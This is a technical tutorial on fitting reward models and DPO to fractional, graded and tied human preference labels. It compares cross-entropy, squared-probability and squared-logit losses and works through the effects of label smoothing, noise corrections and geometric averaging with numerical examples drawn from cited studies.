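# Fitting fractional, graded and tied preference labels with cross-entropy and squared losses

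## Comparisons, reward differences and kinds of label

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards behaviour that people can recognise as good but cannot easily specify in advance. In the basic recipe given by Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

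The scores can't be observed directly. Raters mostly supply comparisons, judging which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them. The meaning of the fitted scores depends on two choices. The first is how to record each judgement as a number, since raters may disagree with each other, grade their preference or declare a tie. The second is which loss to use, the loss being the measure of misfit that training minimises.

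### From a reward difference to a probability

Δ is the reward model's score for the first response minus its score for the second. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns any value of Δ into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(1.386) is 0.8. Its inverse is the logit, or log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so its logit is the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Swapping the two responses changes the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 and Δ from 1.386 to −1.386.

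The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, relates the reward difference Δ to people's choices. Lambert starts from a form in which each item has a positive strength, and the first item wins with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two. For example, strengths of 4 and 1 give a probability of 0.8. If each strength is the exponential of a score, the fraction reduces to σ(Δ), so the model's one assumption is that a rater prefers the first response with probability σ(Δ). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) identifies the model with the binary logit that economists use for choices between two options.

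Small changes to the assumption alter the reward difference Δ inferred from the same comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. A response that wins 80% of its comparisons then has σ(Δ) = 0.833, since 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.833 = 0.8, and Δ rises from 1.386 to 1.609.

Comparisons also don't determine the level of the scores, because the procedure is, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither Δ nor the predicted probability. The constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state that two reward functions are equivalent, and imply the same preferences,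 if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Researchers set the level by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation, while *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. A trained network will output some level for each prompt, but no comparison in the data supports reading a 3 on one prompt as better than a 1 on another.

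The unit of Δ is a convention too. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a model in which the noise in people's judgements varies by prompt, and the probability of a choice depends on the reward gap divided by that noise. Doubling both the gap and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so choices determine only their ratio. Ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting sets the noise to 1 for every prompt. A small fitted Δ may therefore come from two responses of similar quality, or from a prompt on which people's judgements are noisy.

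### Labels and losses

Let y be the number recorded for a comparison, from 0 (full support for the second response) to 1 (full support for the first), with 1/2 as neutral. This is a fractional label, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls a soft label. A binary label is the special case that records one choice and can only be 0 or 1. It is sometimes more convenient to centre the scale on a tie with c = 2y − 1, so that y = 0.8 becomes c = 0.6 and swapping the responses flips the sign of c. The expected label, η, is the average of y over all the labels that a given pair would receive. For binary labels, η is the probability that the first response wins.

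The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −y log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) log σ(−Δ). At Δ = 1.386, a label of 1 gives a loss of −log 0.8 = 0.223, and a label of 0 gives a loss of −log 0.2 = 1.609. Reward-modelling code often puts the chosen response first, so y is always 1 and only the first term remains. The formula also works for fractional labels. At the same Δ, a label of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500.

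A squared loss has the form (Δ − t)², where t is a target computed from the label. The squared logit loss uses t = logit(y), so for y = 0.8 and Δ = 1 it equals (1 − 1.386)² = 0.149. Using the centred label as the target gives (1 − 0.6)² = 0.160 for the same pair. The target need not relate to probability. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and fitted Δ to the stated amount by squared error.

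With enough data and a flexible enough network, training should approach the population minimiser, the value of Δ that minimises the average loss over unlimited labels for a pair. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first response and each gives a binary label. The average cross-entropy is 0.513 at Δ = 1 and 0.527 at Δ = 2, and it reaches its minimum of 0.500 at the population minimiser, Δ = 1.386.

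### What a label may record

The label y usually records one person's choice, which is weak evidence about η. A single 1 is very likely when η = 0.99, but it also occurs 55% of the time when η = 0.55. Preference datasets typically hold one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so a reward model can only estimate a probability by pooling across similar prompts and responses. Some of the 1s in a dataset were originally grades. Lambert reports that when raters give grades, the most common practice is to keep only the direction of the preference.

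If several people judge the same pair, y can be the share of votes for the first response. Shares from small panels are coarse. Four raters who must each pick a side can produce only five values, and when the true probability is 0.6, the share is 0.75 or 1 nearly half the time. A share also doesn't distinguish raters who are unsure from raters who firmly disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found diverging preferences in about 39% of pairs in one dataset with several raters per pair and 24% in another. Over three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. A share of 0.5 may therefore come from two groups with firm, opposite preferences, but the Bradley-Terry model assigns Δ = 0 to that pair, as it does to two indistinguishable responses.

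The fit depends on whether the dataset keeps each rater's vote or only the majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair. On pairs where raters largely agreed, the average probability for whichever response the model scored higher was 0.79 after training on majority votes and 0.67 after training on each rater's label separately. Neither version clearly separated contested pairs from agreed ones.

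A grade of strength records how much better one response is than the other. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave raters six options, from "slightly better" to "much better" on either side, coded from −3 to 3 with no 0. These are ordered categories, and converting them to y requires a formula that the raters never saw. Khorasani and colleagues, reproducing an earlier method called MMPO, set y = σ(γk) for a grade of strength k and tried values of γ from 0.3 to 2.2. "Slightly better" becomes 0.574 when γ = 0.3 and 0.900 when γ = 2.2. Some models instead learn the spacing of the grades from the data. Raters also use the words differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, grades from one vendor's raters clustered around "better", while those from another's clustered near the middle of the scale, though Wang and colleagues allow that the second group may have had easier prompts.

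How often people choose a response is a poor guide to how much better they think it is. Whitfill and Slocum imagine one pair of responses that differs only by an obvious spelling mistake and another in which one response gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would pick the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equal. In their data, a model trained on stated amounts of money predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The first model had the advantage of being trained on the same quantity it was tested on, so the result is better evidence that the two scales differ than that money is the right scale.

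A tie is a judgement that neither response is better. Christiano and colleagues stored ties as an even split, y = 1/2, and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. Other models treat a tie as a separate outcome with its own probability. But a neutral value in a dataset does not prove that anyone judged a tie. HelpSteer3-Preference contains zeros, although its raters could not choose a tie. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest grades for each pair, dropped pairs where those three differed by more than 2, then averaged the grades and rounded the result. Under these rules, a pair gets 0 only when two raters call one response "slightly better" and the third says the same of the other response, which gives an average of 1/3 or -1/3. As a share of votes, the same three judgements would be 0.67 or 0.33. Wang and colleagues left the zeros out when they trained their reward models.

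The fraction can also come from a model acting as judge. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of runs through a maze. It favoured the second run shown in 56% of pairs, so they queried it twice per pair, swapping the order, and averaged the answers. They then used cross-entropy to fit a reward to the resulting labels, which could be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A label of 0.75 means the judge picked a run in one order and called a draw in the other. It is not an estimate that 75% of people would prefer that run. A label of 0.5 can mean either two draws or two contradictory choices. Other judges output a probability directly, but it may not match the frequency of human choices, so it needs checking for each judge.

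### One stored value, two meanings

Suppose ten raters compare two responses to the same prompt, A and B, with A listed first. In one case, six raters prefer A and four prefer B, so A's share of the votes is 0.6. In the other, all ten find A slightly better, and the dataset happens to code "slightly better" as 0.6.

| | Six of ten prefer A | All ten find A slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional label y | 0.6 | 0.6 |
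| Centred label c | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share who would choose A | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Log-odds of that share | 0.405 | no finite value |

If 0.6 is the probability of choosing A, the log-odds are Δ = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, which suits the divided panel but is far too small for the unanimous one. If 0.6 instead measures how much better A is, it summarizes the unanimous panel fairly but the divided panel badly, because six people may think A is much better and four may think B is much better.

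The unanimous case occurs in real data. Khorasani and colleagues checked the grades in HelpSteer3 by holding out one rater at a time. When the others all leaned slightly the same way, the held-out rater took their side 96% of the time. The dataset's filter inflates that figure because it keeps only the closest grades, but 0.6 would still be far off as a forecast of the next rater's choice. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes the same difficulty with emotion labels. An average over graded ratings preserves uncertainty without showing whether raters doubted that an emotion was present or only how strong it was. The paper recommends keeping the individual judgements alongside any aggregate. Without them, no choice of loss can distinguish the two panels.

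### The same losses applied to a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. It treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward of a response, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the language model in training and a frozen reference model give to that response, and β is a positive constant. The formula comes from writing down the policy that best trades reward against distance from the reference, then solving for the reward, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also shows. The solution contains one more term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels in Δ. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the first response by 5 and lowered that of the second by 3. Then Δ = 0.1 × (5 + 3) = 0.8, the predicted probability is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and any of the losses above applies unchanged. Rawat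 shows that omitting the prompt term can change how rewards compare across prompts, using the example of an engine that an operator can keep or replace. The original rewards for keeping and replacing are 1.0 and −0.5 at low mileage, and 0.2 and −0.5 at high mileage. DPO's formula gives 0.239 and −1.261, then 0.301 and −0.399. The differences of 1.5 and 0.7 are unchanged, but keeping a low-mileage engine, originally the best of the four outcomes, now scores below keeping a high-mileage one.

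The loss depends only on the numbers in the dataset, whether Δ comes from a reward model or a policy. A pair can have η = 0.8 because every label was 0.8, or because four labels in five were 1 and the rest were 0, and two losses can differ in how they treat those records. We therefore need to know which function of the labels Δ estimates under each loss.

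## Cross-entropy on binary choices and on fractions

Under cross-entropy, the reward difference Δ estimates the log-odds of the average label, so four labels of 1 and one of 0 give the same Δ as five labels of 0.8. The explanation starts with binary labels, for which cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood of the observed choice.

### The likelihood of a choice

In the Bradley-Terry model, a binary label has probability σ(Δ) if y = 1 and 1 − σ(Δ) if y = 0, or σ(Δ)^y × (1 − σ(Δ))^(1−y) in both cases. If raters choose independently, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. The maximum-likelihood scores are those that maximise this product, or equivalently minimise its negative logarithm, which is a sum over comparisons. Since 1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ), each comparison contributes −y log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) log σ(−Δ), which is the cross-entropy.

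The derivative of log σ(Δ) is 1 − σ(Δ), and the derivative of log σ(−Δ) is −σ(Δ). The gradient of the loss is therefore −y(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − y)σ(Δ), which simplifies to σ(Δ) − y, the predicted probability minus the label. At Δ = 1.386 the prediction is 0.8. A label of 1 then gives a gradient of −0.2, which raises Δ, and a label of 0 gives a gradient of 0.8, which lowers Δ four times as strongly. If four labels in five are 1, the gradients average to zero at this Δ.

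The gradient averaged over all labels for a pair is σ(Δ) − η. It increases with Δ and is zero only at Δ = logit(η), so the loss has its only minimum there. If η is exactly 1, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows and has no finite minimiser.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) expresses the same result through the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Cross-entropy equals the divergence between the label's distribution and the model's, plus the entropy of the label, which doesn't depend on Δ. For y = 0.7 the entropy is 0.611, so even a perfect fit has that much loss. A high loss may mean that raters disagree, so it is a poor measure of how well the scores fit until one subtracts the entropy.

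### Votes, fractions and majority labels

Suppose ten people compare two responses and seven prefer the first. A dataset might record this in several ways.

| Record | Total loss | Fitted Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Seven labels of 1 and three of 0 | −7 log σ(Δ) − 3 log σ(−Δ) | 0.847 |
| Ten labels of 0.7 | −7 log σ(Δ) − 3 log σ(−Δ) | 0.847 |
| One label of 0.7 | −0.7 log σ(Δ) − 0.3 log σ(−Δ) | 0.847 |
| One majority label of 1 | −log σ(Δ) | no finite value |

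The first two losses are identical at every Δ, so they have the same gradients and the same minimum, at Δ = log(7/3) ≈ 0.847. The majority label discards the three dissenting votes, so its loss keeps falling as Δ rises. In a real network, shared parameters and limited training time keep Δ finite, but its size then depends on them rather than on the 7–3 split.

A single label of 0.7 has the same minimiser as the ten votes it summarises, but a tenth of their weight. This matters when the network can't fit every pair separately. Suppose it must give the same Δ to this pair and to another on which two people split 1 to 1. Pooling the votes gives 8 to 4 and Δ = 0.693. Averaging the two fractions gives 0.6 and Δ = 0.405, because the two-person panel counts as much as the ten-person one. Multiplying each fraction's loss by its number of votes restores the original likelihood.

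*VPO* (2024) instead uses the vote counts to make a Bayesian estimate of each probability. A vote of 14 to 9 becomes 0.6 instead of 0.609, and 15 to 14 becomes 0.52. These figures match the result of adding one imaginary vote to each side before computing the share. Labels from large panels hardly change, but the same rule turns a single vote for the first response into 2/3. If every pair has only one vote and the true η is 0.8, the average adjusted label is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, and Δ falls from 1.386 to 0.405 however many pairs the dataset contains. The adjustment is sensible for one pair in isolation, but in a network that already pools evidence across pairs, it shrinks the reward differences without adding information.

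### Why the loss needs only the mean

The minimiser is logit(η) whether the labels y are vote shares, coded grades or a judge's outputs. This is because cross-entropy is linear in y for a fixed Δ, so its average over any collection of labels equals its value at their mean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the inability to model ties among the limitations of the Bradley-Terry model, which does allow a rater only two answers. The loss can still be computed for a tie stored as 1/2, and its minimum is at Δ = 0 if all labels for the pair are ties.

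Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, built a regression method on this property. They wanted to explain the proportion of a firm's workers who contribute to its 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, using features such as how much the employer matches contributions. The common approach was to convert each proportion to log-odds and fit a linear regression. But log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, and about 40% of the plans had a participation rate of exactly 1. Corrections existed for proportions from groups of known size, but Papke and Wooldridge were reluctant to alter so much of the data, and some fractions, such as the share of income a person gives to charity, don't come from counting a group. Even without extreme values, average log-odds don't determine the average proportion, which they cared about.

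They instead modelled the mean directly by applying a function such as the sigmoid to a weighted sum of the plan's features, and fitted the weights by maximising y log(prediction) + (1 − y) log(1 − prediction). This is cross-entropy with its sign reversed. For fractions it is a quasi-likelihood, because it has the form of a likelihood for binary data though the data aren't binary. They showed that if the formula for the mean is correct, the estimates approach the right values as the data grow, whatever the distribution of y around that mean. Labels of exactly 0 or 1 need no adjustment. The beta distribution, an alternative model for fractions, gives exact 0s and 1s zero probability, and its estimate of the mean may not approach the right value if the data don't follow that distribution.

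Standard errors that treat each vote share as a single choice are too large, because the share from ten independent votes has a variance of η(1 − η)/10, a tenth of the variance of one binary label. Papke and Wooldridge computed standard errors from the observed residuals instead. They also deliberately ignored group sizes, arguing that this need not reduce precision under their assumptions. In reward modelling, weighting pairs by their number of votes doesn't change the population minimiser if the network can match η for every pair. If it can't, the weighting leads to a closer fit on pairs with more votes.

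Even when cross-entropy fits the mean label correctly, that mean may not measure anything useful. For the unanimous panel whose "slightly better" was coded as 0.6, cross-entropy fits only the log-odds of that code. The label may also come from another model's scores. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that the RPO algorithm amounts to cross-entropy with soft labels computed from such scores. If the scores are 3 and 1, the label is σ(2) = 0.881 and the minimiser is Δ = 2, so training copies the other model's score difference.

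### Ordinal feedback and the assumption of unbiased raters

Graded labels would be as good as votes under a stronger assumption. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, assume that the average label for each pair equals the probability that a randomly drawn member of the population prefers the first response. If the only labels are 0 and 1, this is the usual assumption about binary choices. If raters can also answer 0.5 and the true probability is 0.8, the assumption holds when, for example, 40% answer 0.5 and 60% answer 1. All scales that satisfy the assumption have the same expected cross-entropy at every Δ, and so the same minimiser.

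The labeling schemes may still differ in how much data they need. In the example with a true probability of 0.8, binary labels have a variance of 0.16, three-level labels have a variance of 0.06, and a constant label of 0.8 has zero variance. The gradient σ(Δ) − y has the same variance as the label, so finer labels make training steadier.

Liu and colleagues make this precise with Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit noise. Assign each training comparison a random sign, +1 or −1, and multiply its loss by that sign. Then find the model in the class that makes the signed losses add up to the largest total. The Rademacher complexity is that largest total divided by the number of comparisons, averaged over random signs and random datasets:

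(1/n) × E[max over models of Σ sᵢ × lossᵢ]

A high value means that, for a random sequence of coin flips, there is usually some model in the class whose losses correlate with the flips. Standard theorems use the complexity to bound how far the average loss on new data can exceed the loss on the training data.

Liu and colleagues proved that the complexity can't increase when labels become finer. One set of labels is finer than another if adding noise that leaves its mean unchanged could recreate the coarser set. For instance, a coin toss can turn a 0.5 into a 0 or a 1. Every unbiased graded scale is therefore finer than a binary one. The theorem holds because each model's signed total is a straight-line function of the labels, so the largest total is a convex function of them, and averaging out noise in the input of a convex function can't raise its expected value. The theorem doesn't guarantee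 that the complexity will fall, and it gives no estimate of how much accuracy will improve.

To measure the improvement, they used a 27-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the population. They converted its score differences into probabilities, then sampled labels at four levels of detail for the same collection of comparisons. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs outside the training data. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

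| Training labels | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain from finer labels came from adding a middle value. On held-out pairs from the training collection, exact probabilities improved accuracy over binary labels by at most about half a percentage point. Because the labels were sampled to have the correct mean, the experiment shows how much finer labels help when that condition holds, but not whether human grades meet it.

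In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the proportion of ties among 32,768 comparisons. Without ties, Gemma ranked 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but its cross-entropy against the stand-in's probabilities was 6.48, compared with 0.693 for setting Δ = 0 on every pair. Its reward differences mostly had the right sign but were far too large. When a quarter of the comparisons were ties, cross-entropy fell to 0.60 and accuracy rose to 94.7%. RewardBench accuracy improved less consistently, rising from 83.2% to 84.9% with a quarter ties but falling to 82.4% with three quarters. With only ties, cross-entropy settled at 0.693 and the model could no longer rank responses, as expected when equal scores fit the data perfectly.

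The assumption of unbiasedness is much harder to satisfy when raters use "slightly better" differently. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that the phrase means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Suppose that nine in ten raters prefer A, and that bold raters always answer "better", coded as 1 or 0, while cautious raters always answer "slightly better", coded as 0.75 or 0.25. A panel of bold raters gives an average label of 0.9 and Δ = 2.197. A panel of cautious raters gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7 and Δ = 0.847. An even mixture gives 0.8 and Δ = 1.386. The same share prefers A in all three cases. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because the cautious ones all err towards 1/2.

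Liu and colleagues support their assumption with Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. But those people all guessed in pounds, and the two vendors' grades in HelpSteer3-Preference suggest that raters have no comparable shared unit for "slightly better". The proposed guideline provides a unit by asking raters to forecast other people's preferences instead of stating their own. This might work, but the experiments involved no human raters.

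Results with real grades are less favourable. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on two datasets of human grades. In five of the six combinations, cross-entropy with a fixed probability for each grade had a lower average RewardBench score than their method, which learns the grade boundaries, though one of those gaps was only 0.2 percentage points. This is what one would expect if the fixed probabilities were wrong, although the methods differ in other ways too. More generally, finer labels can't be expected to do better once something distorts their mean. When *ADPO* (2025) compared hard and soft labels under synthetic noise, hard labels did better in 7 of 12 scenarios, including two of the three with heavy noise, while soft labels did better in two of the three with a shift between training and test data.

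### Squared error on the probability

Squared error on probabilities, like cross-entropy, estimates the mean label. Averaged over labels, (σ(Δ) − y)² equals (σ(Δ) − η)² plus the variance of y. The variance doesn't depend on Δ, so the minimiser is again logit(η). Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, proves a version of this for a model that learns an increasing curve in place of the sigmoid. When several pairs must share one predicted probability, the mean of their win shares minimises both losses, with draws counting as half a win. Unlike the squared logit loss, this squared error compares probabilities, so it remains finite for labels of 0 and 1.

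The gradient of the squared error is 2(σ(Δ) − y)σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), and the last two factors make it tiny when the model is confident. If Δ = −5 and the label is 1, the gradient is −0.993 under cross-entropy but only −0.013 under squared error. With squared error, a model that starts out confidently wrong may therefore take a long time to recover, but a mislabelled pair also has less effect on a model that is confidently right.

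Cross-entropy and squared error can also give different scores when no set of scores matches every η. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 90% of the time. The A–C difference has to be the sum of the other two, so the scores can't match all three probabilities. With equal weight on each pair, the two smaller differences are each 1.63 under cross-entropy and 2.06 under squared error. Papke and Wooldridge noted that squared error on the mean is also sound, but generally less precise for fractions, whose variance changes with the mean.

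Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use this squared error to represent disagreement. They train an ensemble of reward models, treating each as a voter, and aim for the weighted share of models that prefer a response to equal the share of annotators who do. They train the first model by minimising (σ(Δ) − y)², where y is the vote share, and each later model on the gap between the vote shares and the ensemble so far. They chose squared error because it suits those later steps, but say that cross-entropy would also work. Their general formulation allows any proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability.

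Halpern and colleagues prove that the measured error exceeds the true error by the average of η(1 − η)/n, where n is the number of annotators per pair, so smaller panels inflate it more. With four annotators and η = 0.7, even a perfect model would have an expected measured error of 0.0525. The excess is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had lower calibration error on held-out prompts than the best possible single model that always votes with the majority. With a 70% majority, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.3² = 0.09. But the benchmark restricts a single reward model to a vote of 0 or 1, while its probability σ(Δ) matches the 70% exactly at Δ = 0.847. The result therefore supports using several models when each must give a definite ranking, but it doesn't show that one model can't fit vote shares.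 Also, only the first model's Δ estimates logit(η). Later models may have a negative target, and because σ(Δ) is always positive, it can approach that target only as Δ falls without limit.

### Label smoothing and conservative DPO

Label smoothing turns binary labels into fractions without asking anyone for more information. It replaces every 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε, where ε is a small constant. The average label becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)η, so the minimiser of the cross-entropy is

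Δ = logit(ε + (1 − 2ε)η).

With ε = 0.1, a pair with η = 0.8 has an average label of 0.74, and Δ falls from 1.386 to 1.046. When η = 1, the minimiser is logit(0.9) = 2.197 instead of infinity. Smoothing preserves the order of the reward differences and leaves Δ = 0 unchanged, but it shrinks large differences more than small ones.

Conservative DPO applies smoothing to DPO. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes it as a way to limit the damage from incorrect labels by setting ε to the rate of label noise. Smoothing limits the effect of an individual mistake, since at ε = 0.1 a wrong label can no longer push Δ beyond 2.197, but it doesn't undo the noise. If the true η is 0.8 and 10% of labels flip at random, the recorded average is already 0.74, and smoothing moves it further towards 1/2.

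| Loss, with 10% of labels flipped | Probability fitted | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.740 | 1.046 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| Flips included in the model's prediction | 0.800 | 1.386 |

The last row uses the exact likelihood. If labels flip with probability ε, the chance of recording a 1 is (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ), and setting this to 0.74 gives σ(Δ) = 0.8. Christiano and colleagues made the same kind of correction when they assumed that 10% of answers were random, which corresponds to ε = 0.05. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives conservative DPO by starting from this likelihood and moving the logarithm inside the weighted sum. Because the logarithm is concave, the result is an upper bound on the correct loss. However, the bound has a different minimiser. Allowing for flips should increase Δ,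 but smoothing reduces it.

Another method, robust DPO, corrects the labels instead. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) gives a form of its loss that is equivalent to cross-entropy with a label of (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) for the recorded winner. With ε = 0.1, labels of 1 and 0 become 1.125 and −0.125. Their average is 0.74 × 1.125 − 0.26 × 0.125 = 0.8, so the population minimiser is correct. However, the loss is unstable on individual pairs. For a single label of 1.125, its gradient is σ(Δ) − 1.125, which is negative for every Δ, so the loss falls without limit as Δ grows.

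### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes an alternative in which the fraction y controls how strongly a pair affects training instead of setting a target for Δ. The language model gives the preferred response probability π₁ and the other response probability π₂. The method modifies DPO by replacing π₁ with the geometric average π₁^y × π₂^(1−y), and π₂ with π₁^(1−y) × π₂^y. It makes the same replacement in the reference model and ignores the normalising constants. Taking logarithms and subtracting then turns Δ into (2y − 1)Δ, so the loss is −log σ(cΔ), where c = 2y − 1 is the centred label.

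Its gradient is −c(1 − σ(cΔ)). At Δ = 0 this equals the gradient of cross-entropy, but the two soon diverge.

| Label y | Current Δ | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.453 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0 | −0.166 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.253 | −0.093 |

With geometric averaging, a label of 1/2 gives no gradient. Cross-entropy would pull Δ back to 0, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* describes as an unnecessary update when both responses are equally good. Ignoring the pair is reasonable if 1/2 means that nobody knows which response is better. But if the label records an even split among a hundred people, the pair is good evidence that Δ should be near 0, and geometric averaging discards that evidence.

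Votes and fractions are also no longer equivalent under this loss. Seven labels of 1 and three of 0 give Δ = 0.847, because the loss on binary labels is ordinary DPO. With ten labels of 0.7, Δ keeps increasing without limit, only more slowly than with ten labels of 1. A reward difference fitted this way therefore can't be read as the log-odds of a choice.

Geometric averaging may still produce better text. The experiments trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, on labels from the larger PaLM 2-L, which also judged the results. On Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday plans, the trained model's responses beat those of PaLM 2-L in 85.5% of comparisons after geometric averaging, 83.2% after ordinary DPO and 76.0% after conservative DPO, which here means cross-entropy on the soft labels. The figures against GPT-4's responses were 72.4%, 66.2% and 35.7%, in the same order. The spread was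 smaller on Anthropic's dataset of helpful conversations, where the figures against PaLM 2-L were 88.9%, 86.2% and 83.3%. Labels in the original conversation and summarisation datasets were mostly above 0.95, so the experimenters built more closely matched pairs of responses to get more mid-range labels.

Conservative DPO produced the least preferred plans, but it was the best on average at predicting which response the judge would prefer. Ordinary DPO predicted 94.0% of preferences correctly on the kind of pairs it was trained on, but only 61.6% on pairs involving GPT-4.

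*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* attributes this to a mismatch between estimating preferences and generating text, and illustrates it with a simulated choice among 100 actions. The training data had two peaks, one among low-reward actions. Cross-entropy fitted the preferences accurately. But the resulting policy multiplies an action's frequency in the data by the exponential of its reward, and its highest peak was still among the low-reward actions, so decoding that always takes the most likely output would choose one of them. Ordinary DPO and geometric averaging moved probability to better actions because they exaggerated the reward differences. In DPO, reducing β also gives a fixed reward difference more influence over the policy, so part of conservative DPO's disadvantage may come from the choice of β. The published sweep over β on Plasma Plan covers only ordinary DPO, which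 did best at 0.1, and geometric averaging, which did best at 0.3.

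## Squared loss on the logit of a fractional label

The squared logit loss, (Δ − logit(y))², converts each label to log-odds and fits Δ by least squares. Papke and Wooldridge rejected this approach for pension data, partly because labels of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds. Even when every label lies strictly between 0 and 1, the loss generally gives a different Δ from cross-entropy.

### The mean of the logits

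For a given pair, the average of (Δ − logit(y))² equals (Δ − m)² plus the variance of logit(y), where m is the mean of logit(y). Only (Δ − m)² depends on Δ, so the population minimiser is Δ = m. Cross-entropy is instead minimised when Δ equals the log-odds of the mean label.

Suppose a pair receives labels of 0.6 and 0.95 equally often.

| | Squared logit loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Values averaged | 0.405 and 2.944 | 0.6 and 0.95 |
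| Their mean | 1.675 | 0.775 |
| Fitted Δ | 1.675 | 1.237 |
| Fitted probability | 0.842 | 0.775 |

The squared logit loss fits the geometric mean of the labels' odds. Here the labels have odds of 1.5 and 19, so the fitted odds are √(1.5 × 19) = 5.34.

The gap arises because the logit curve gets steeper towards 0 and 1. Raising a label from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.442 to its log-odds, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.504. If a pair's labels vary but all lie on the same side of 1/2, the squared logit loss therefore gives a larger reward difference than cross-entropy.

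When labels fall on both sides of 1/2, the two losses can rank the responses differently. Suppose three labels are 0.7 and the fourth is 0.05. Their mean is 0.5375, so cross-entropy gives Δ = 0.150. The log-odds are 0.847 three times and −2.944 once, so the squared logit loss gives Δ = −0.101. If the labels are vote shares from panels of equal size, the negative Δ is hard to defend, because most of the voters preferred the first response.

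Small errors in labels near 0 or 1 also cause large errors in their targets. Labels of 0.999 and 0.9999 differ by only 0.0009, but their targets are 6.907 and 9.210. Rounding labels to two decimal places would turn both into 1, whose target is infinite.

### Repairing labels of 0 and 1

The logit of 0 or 1 is infinite, so every binary label has an infinite target, as does the vote share of a unanimous panel. Small panels are often unanimous. If five people each independently prefer the first response with probability 0.8, they all agree 33% of the time. Anyone using the squared logit loss must alter or discard these labels, and that choice largely determines the fitted result.

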